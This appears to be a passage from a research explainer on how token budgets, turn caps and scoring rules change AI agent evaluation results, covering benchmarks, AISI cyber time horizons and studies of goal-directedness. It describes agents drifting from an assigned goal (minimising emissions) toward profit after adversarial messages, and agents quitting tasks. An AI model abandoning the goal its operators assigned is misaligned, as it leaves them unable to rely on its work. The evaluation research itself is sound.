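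To avoid endless loops, a separate model ended the run after three or more equivalent answers in a row, which added another way for runs to end. The model being tested could not end a run just by submitting an answer it believed to be right. The experiment therefore measured what models could achieve when encouraged to continue, and it provides little evidence about when they would have stopped without that encouragement.

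| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, in percentage points | Runs that used up the tested budget, with / without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.0% / 5.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 4.2% / 1.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 13.2% / 34.5% |
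| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3% / 7.9% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3, on its own scale | 0.5% / 0.0% |

The average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam have margins of error nearly as large as the gains, and the FrontierMath result covers only 12 problems. The small gains on the software benchmarks are measured from starting budgets that were already large.

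On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues warn that such a plateau is specific to their procedure and may not hold under another. One reason for caution is that almost no HealthBench run used its 10 million tokens (last column of the table), because the harness ended nearly all of them when the model began to repeat itself. The result is good evidence that these models had few new answers to offer, but weak evidence about what they would do with 10 million tokens of useful work. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, a third of the runs without feedback used up their tokens, and all six models were still improving at the limit.

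AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for a wider audience, gives larger figures. It reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks and about 22% on maths and academic tasks, although the budget for Humanity's Last Exam only went up to 5 million. These are probably relative increases, not percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the whole gain from a starting budget of 64,000 tokens was 11.9 points, so the gain from 1 million to 5 million cannot have been 22 points. On FrontierMath, a gain of 11.7 points brought the average to about 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%. The 25% for software is harder to check because the paper measures those gains from much larger starting budgets. If it is also relative, it amounts to about 13 points.

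### The same number of tokens under different rules

Two studies with the same token budget can get different scores from the same model if they count success differently. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. Compared with accepting only the first submission, this raised success by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they did not. A user who receives only one answer would not get the full benefit, because models sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

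Researchers can also divide a budget among several shorter runs and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs with a tenth of the tokens each together solved 60.6% of the questions, compared with 41.7% for one long run. On FrontierMath, the difference was less than 3 points, and three of the newest models did slightly better with one long run.

Converting one kind of limit into another is difficult too. Published results for SWE-Bench Pro used caps of 50 to 250 turns, and McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs that this range corresponds to 473,000 to 16 million tokens. The largest turn cap is five times the smallest but allows 34 times as many tokens, mainly because the model re-reads a growing conversation at every turn.

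Readers often lack the information to make any conversion. McFadyen and colleagues looked for stopping limits in 61 published sources, including papers, company announcements and leaderboards:

| Setting | Sources that did not document it |
|---|---|
| Turn cap | 93% |
| Cost cap | 93% |
| Time limit | 77% |
| Token budget | 69% |
| Number of submissions allowed | 46% |

Some of these evaluations may have had no such cap, but a source that omits the setting leaves the reader unable to tell.

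### Why the longest tasks are cut off first

A fixed budget affects some tasks more than others. Across 211 software tasks from the research organisation METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that tasks that take a skilled person longer also took agents more tokens, even in the successful run that used the fewest. If that run used 10 million tokens on a given task, a 2.5-million-token cap would have cut off every recorded success on it.

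The number of tokens an agent needs follows a rough power law, rising with the time a person would take raised to an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also says that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a one-minute task and millions on an hour-long one. Those examples are best treated as loose illustrations, because even with an exponent of 1.0, a task 60 times as long should need only 60 times as many tokens.

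The Last Ones, an AISI cybersecurity exercise that simulates an attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If the power law held exactly and other tasks were equally demanding, a budget of 2.5 million tokens would be enough for tasks that take an expert up to about 35 minutes at an exponent of 0.7, or 100 minutes at an exponent of 1. With that budget, an agent would fail longer tasks even if it had the skill to complete them and never gave up.

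Agents may be more likely to quit on long, difficult tasks. A tight budget cuts off many runs on those tasks before the agent can quit, so most of the recorded quits will come from short tasks. With a larger budget, the recorded quit rate can rise simply because more of the difficult runs continue long enough to end in a quit.

### Time horizons and two different trends

A time horizon describes an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. AISI measures length by how long a task takes a human, and sets the horizon at the length where a model has an 80% chance of success on its narrower cybersecurity tasks. To see how the budget affects the horizon, AISI estimated each horizon from the successes that agents had achieved within a given number of tokens.

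For the strongest models, the estimated horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. A study reporting 2 hours and another reporting 14 could therefore be describing the same models.

The higher estimates are also less certain. AISI has said elsewhere that its longer time horizons rest on only six tasks that take people eight hours or more. Without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate horizons for some of the latest models. It keeps the cap so that it can compare models, and accepts that the results understate what the models can do.

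The budget also changes how fast progress appears to be. AISI has published two trends that are easy to confuse:

- Over the period since late 2024, it estimated that the horizon on its cybersecurity tasks doubled every 4.7 months, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens.
- For models released over the past year, it compared the trend at 2.5 million tokens with the trend at 50 million and found the second about 60% steeper.

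The 60% figure applies only to models from the past year. For this comparison, The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports doubling times of 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million tokens and 40 to 50 days at 50 million, without explaining the ranges. The doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 143 days, is much longer than 67 to 91 days, even though both come from the smaller budget. The difference must come from the choice of models and period, or from how AISI fitted the trend. Making the 4.7-month trend 60% steeper would give a doubling time of 2.9 months, which AISI did not report for either period.

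### Large, matched or realistic budgets

Large budgets are easiest to justify when the purpose is to find out what a determined user could get a model to do. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An assessment that stopped at 10 million would have listed those tasks as beyond the models' abilities. The average run at the larger budget cost about $10 and no run cost more than $60, although the total cost of an evaluation grows with the number of tasks and repeats.

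Large budgets have diminishing returns. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points, so a gain that takes 1 million tokens at the low end can take 25 million at the high end. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it examined.

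*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared long runs with repeated short ones. It rated solutions on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to convert the odds of winning into points. The best of ten independent attempts has odds of 10 to 1 of beating a single attempt by an equally good rival, which is worth 400 points on this scale. Repeated attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Agents kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but with the benchmarks pooled, every system gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase at the largest budgets. At those budgets, it would have been better to use extra tokens on new attempts than on continuing the same one, provided that someone could pick out the best attempt.

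AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by its cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high for a very small budget because few runs succeed, and high for a very large one because runs continue after they have gone irretrievably wrong. It is lowest somewhere in between. In the worked example at the start of this section, every cap gives 50 turns per success because the agent's chance of succeeding doesn't change from turn to turn. A rising cost per success in real data is therefore a sign that the remaining runs have become less promising or that each turn costs more.

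If one model receives 2.5 million tokens and another receives 50 million, we can't attribute the difference in their scores to the models. Testing both at a single matched budget can also mislead. Newer models often benefit more from extra tokens, so a small budget hides part of their advantage. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over the same wide range of budgets and reporting the full curve of scores against budget.

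Small budgets are still useful for some comparisons. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart using 20 runs, each cut off at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation could use more than a thousand times as many tokens, with five runs on each of 107 tasks and up to 50 million tokens per run. The short runs were poor predictors of which new tasks a newer model would solve.

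A realistic budget also makes a study of persistence more useful to operators. An operator who gives an agent 100 turns needs to know how often it quits within 100 turns, not how it behaves at turn 1,500. A researcher who wants to know whether the agent would ever abandon a goal needs much longer runs, so neither can use a quit rate measured for the other's purpose.

### Settings in studies of goal-directedness

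Studies that set out to measure how strongly models pursue goals depend on similar choices. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. In one of their tasks, an agent had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several toy blocks, and could measure the blocks as often as it liked with an inaccurate tool. The researchers tested separately how well each model measured a block when it had nothing else to do. From this they calculated how tall a tower it could build if it made full use of that ability. The score is

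(actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result).

If random choices give a 15 cm tower and full use of the model's abilities would give an 18 cm tower, a model that builds a 17 cm tower scores 0.67.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, the tendency to move away from an assigned goal over time. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. Some received messages arguing for profit instead, and others were told to pursue profit for a while and then return to the original goal.

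| Setting | Everitt and colleagues | Arike and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | A limit of usually about 100 steps | 30 trading quarters, or 10 after up to 64 spent on the temporary goal |
| Runs that exceeded the limit | Excluded from the analysis | None, since every run had a fixed length |
| Token budget | Not reported | No cap in the main text; the longest runs passed 100,000 tokens |
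| Time limit | Not reported | None in the main text |
| Reasoning effort | Not reported; thinking models left out | No reasoning models tested |
| Context | Abilities mostly tested in a fresh conversation | Earlier trading stayed in the conversation |
| Repeats | 30 per task and number of blocks | 20 |

A quarter in the trading simulation involves several tool calls, so 30 quarters is a longer run than 30 steps with the blocks.

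Everitt and colleagues' main finding, that most models did not make full use of their abilities, would probably hold with a larger step limit. Often the reason was that the models took too few measurements, and some arithmetic suggests that they had room for more. The tool's typical error was 10% of a block's height, or about 0.75 cm for an average block. With five blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall, neighbours in the height order differ by about 0.8 cm on average. Measuring each block once gives a typical error of 1.1 cm in the difference between two blocks. Measuring each block 15 times would reduce that error to 0.3 cm and use 75 steps. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway.

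A much tighter limit could change the score, because the full task takes more steps than measuring a single block. If the limit interrupted only the full task and reduced the tower in the earlier example from 17 cm to 16 cm, the score would fall from 0.67 to 0.33 even though the model's motivation had not changed. The excluded runs matter less, since Everitt and colleagues report that they were rare for the larger models. In some of the smaller models' excluded runs, the model may have been unusually diligent, and in others it may have been stuck in a loop.

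Their additional test of persistence is more sensitive to a cap. The agent had to build a 15-block tower, which fell down partway through, and could then rebuild it or give up. Picking up and stacking 14 blocks takes at least 28 actions. With a cap of 40, an agent that started again after a late collapse could not finish, and its final tower would look much like one that an agent had abandoned.

Higher reasoning effort could raise or lower the score. It often leads to more checking, so a reasoning model might take more measurements in the full task. But the model might also measure better in the separate test, which would raise the standard for its score. A modern replication would need to report the effort level for every run, because defaults differ between models and change over time.

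Run length matters more for Arike and colleagues' conclusions. All their models drifted more the longer they had pursued the temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. Sonnet's good result therefore applies to runs of that length, and longer runs might have shown more drift. The four models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using the test to compare future models because it is too short and simple.

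They also found that agents drifted more by failing to sell the wrong stocks than by buying them. The ten-quarter limit may have exaggerated this difference. Suppose an agent returns to its original goal with 95% of its portfolio in high-emission stocks and reduces that share by 5 percentage points each quarter. An agent that never had the temporary goal would hold 5%. After ten quarters, the first agent still holds 45% and gets a drift score of 0.40. After 18 quarters, its score would be zero.

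Equal token counts would not be enough to make two drift studies comparable either. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared. The content of the context therefore mattered more than its length, and the researchers suspect that agents were copying their own earlier behaviour. Compaction could reduce drift by removing examples of that behaviour, or increase it by removing the original goal. Choices about what an agent retains can change results greatly, as they did with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3.

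A 2026 successor, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, instead compares an agent's path through a grid with the best possible path, on grids of different sizes. A single step cap for all grids in such a design would penalise agents on the larger ones. Crossing a 5 × 5 grid from corner to corner takes at least 8 moves and crossing a 15 × 15 grid at least 28, so a cap of 30 would leave 22 spare moves on the small grid and 2 on the large one. An agent that took a few wrong turns could look goal-directed on the small grid but aimless on the large one, because it could run out of moves there.

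The 2026 studies that record quitting directly also allow runs of different lengths, from 100 actions per task in ScrambleToolBench to 2,000 turns per run in Kang and colleagues' experiment. ScrambleToolBench reports quits as a share of failures, while Kang and colleagues counted stops as a share of all runs, including those in which the model declared itself finished. Even if both had used the same definition, a 100-turn cap in Kang and colleagues' experiment would have cut off every run that stopped later, so the models would have appeared to end fewer runs by choice.
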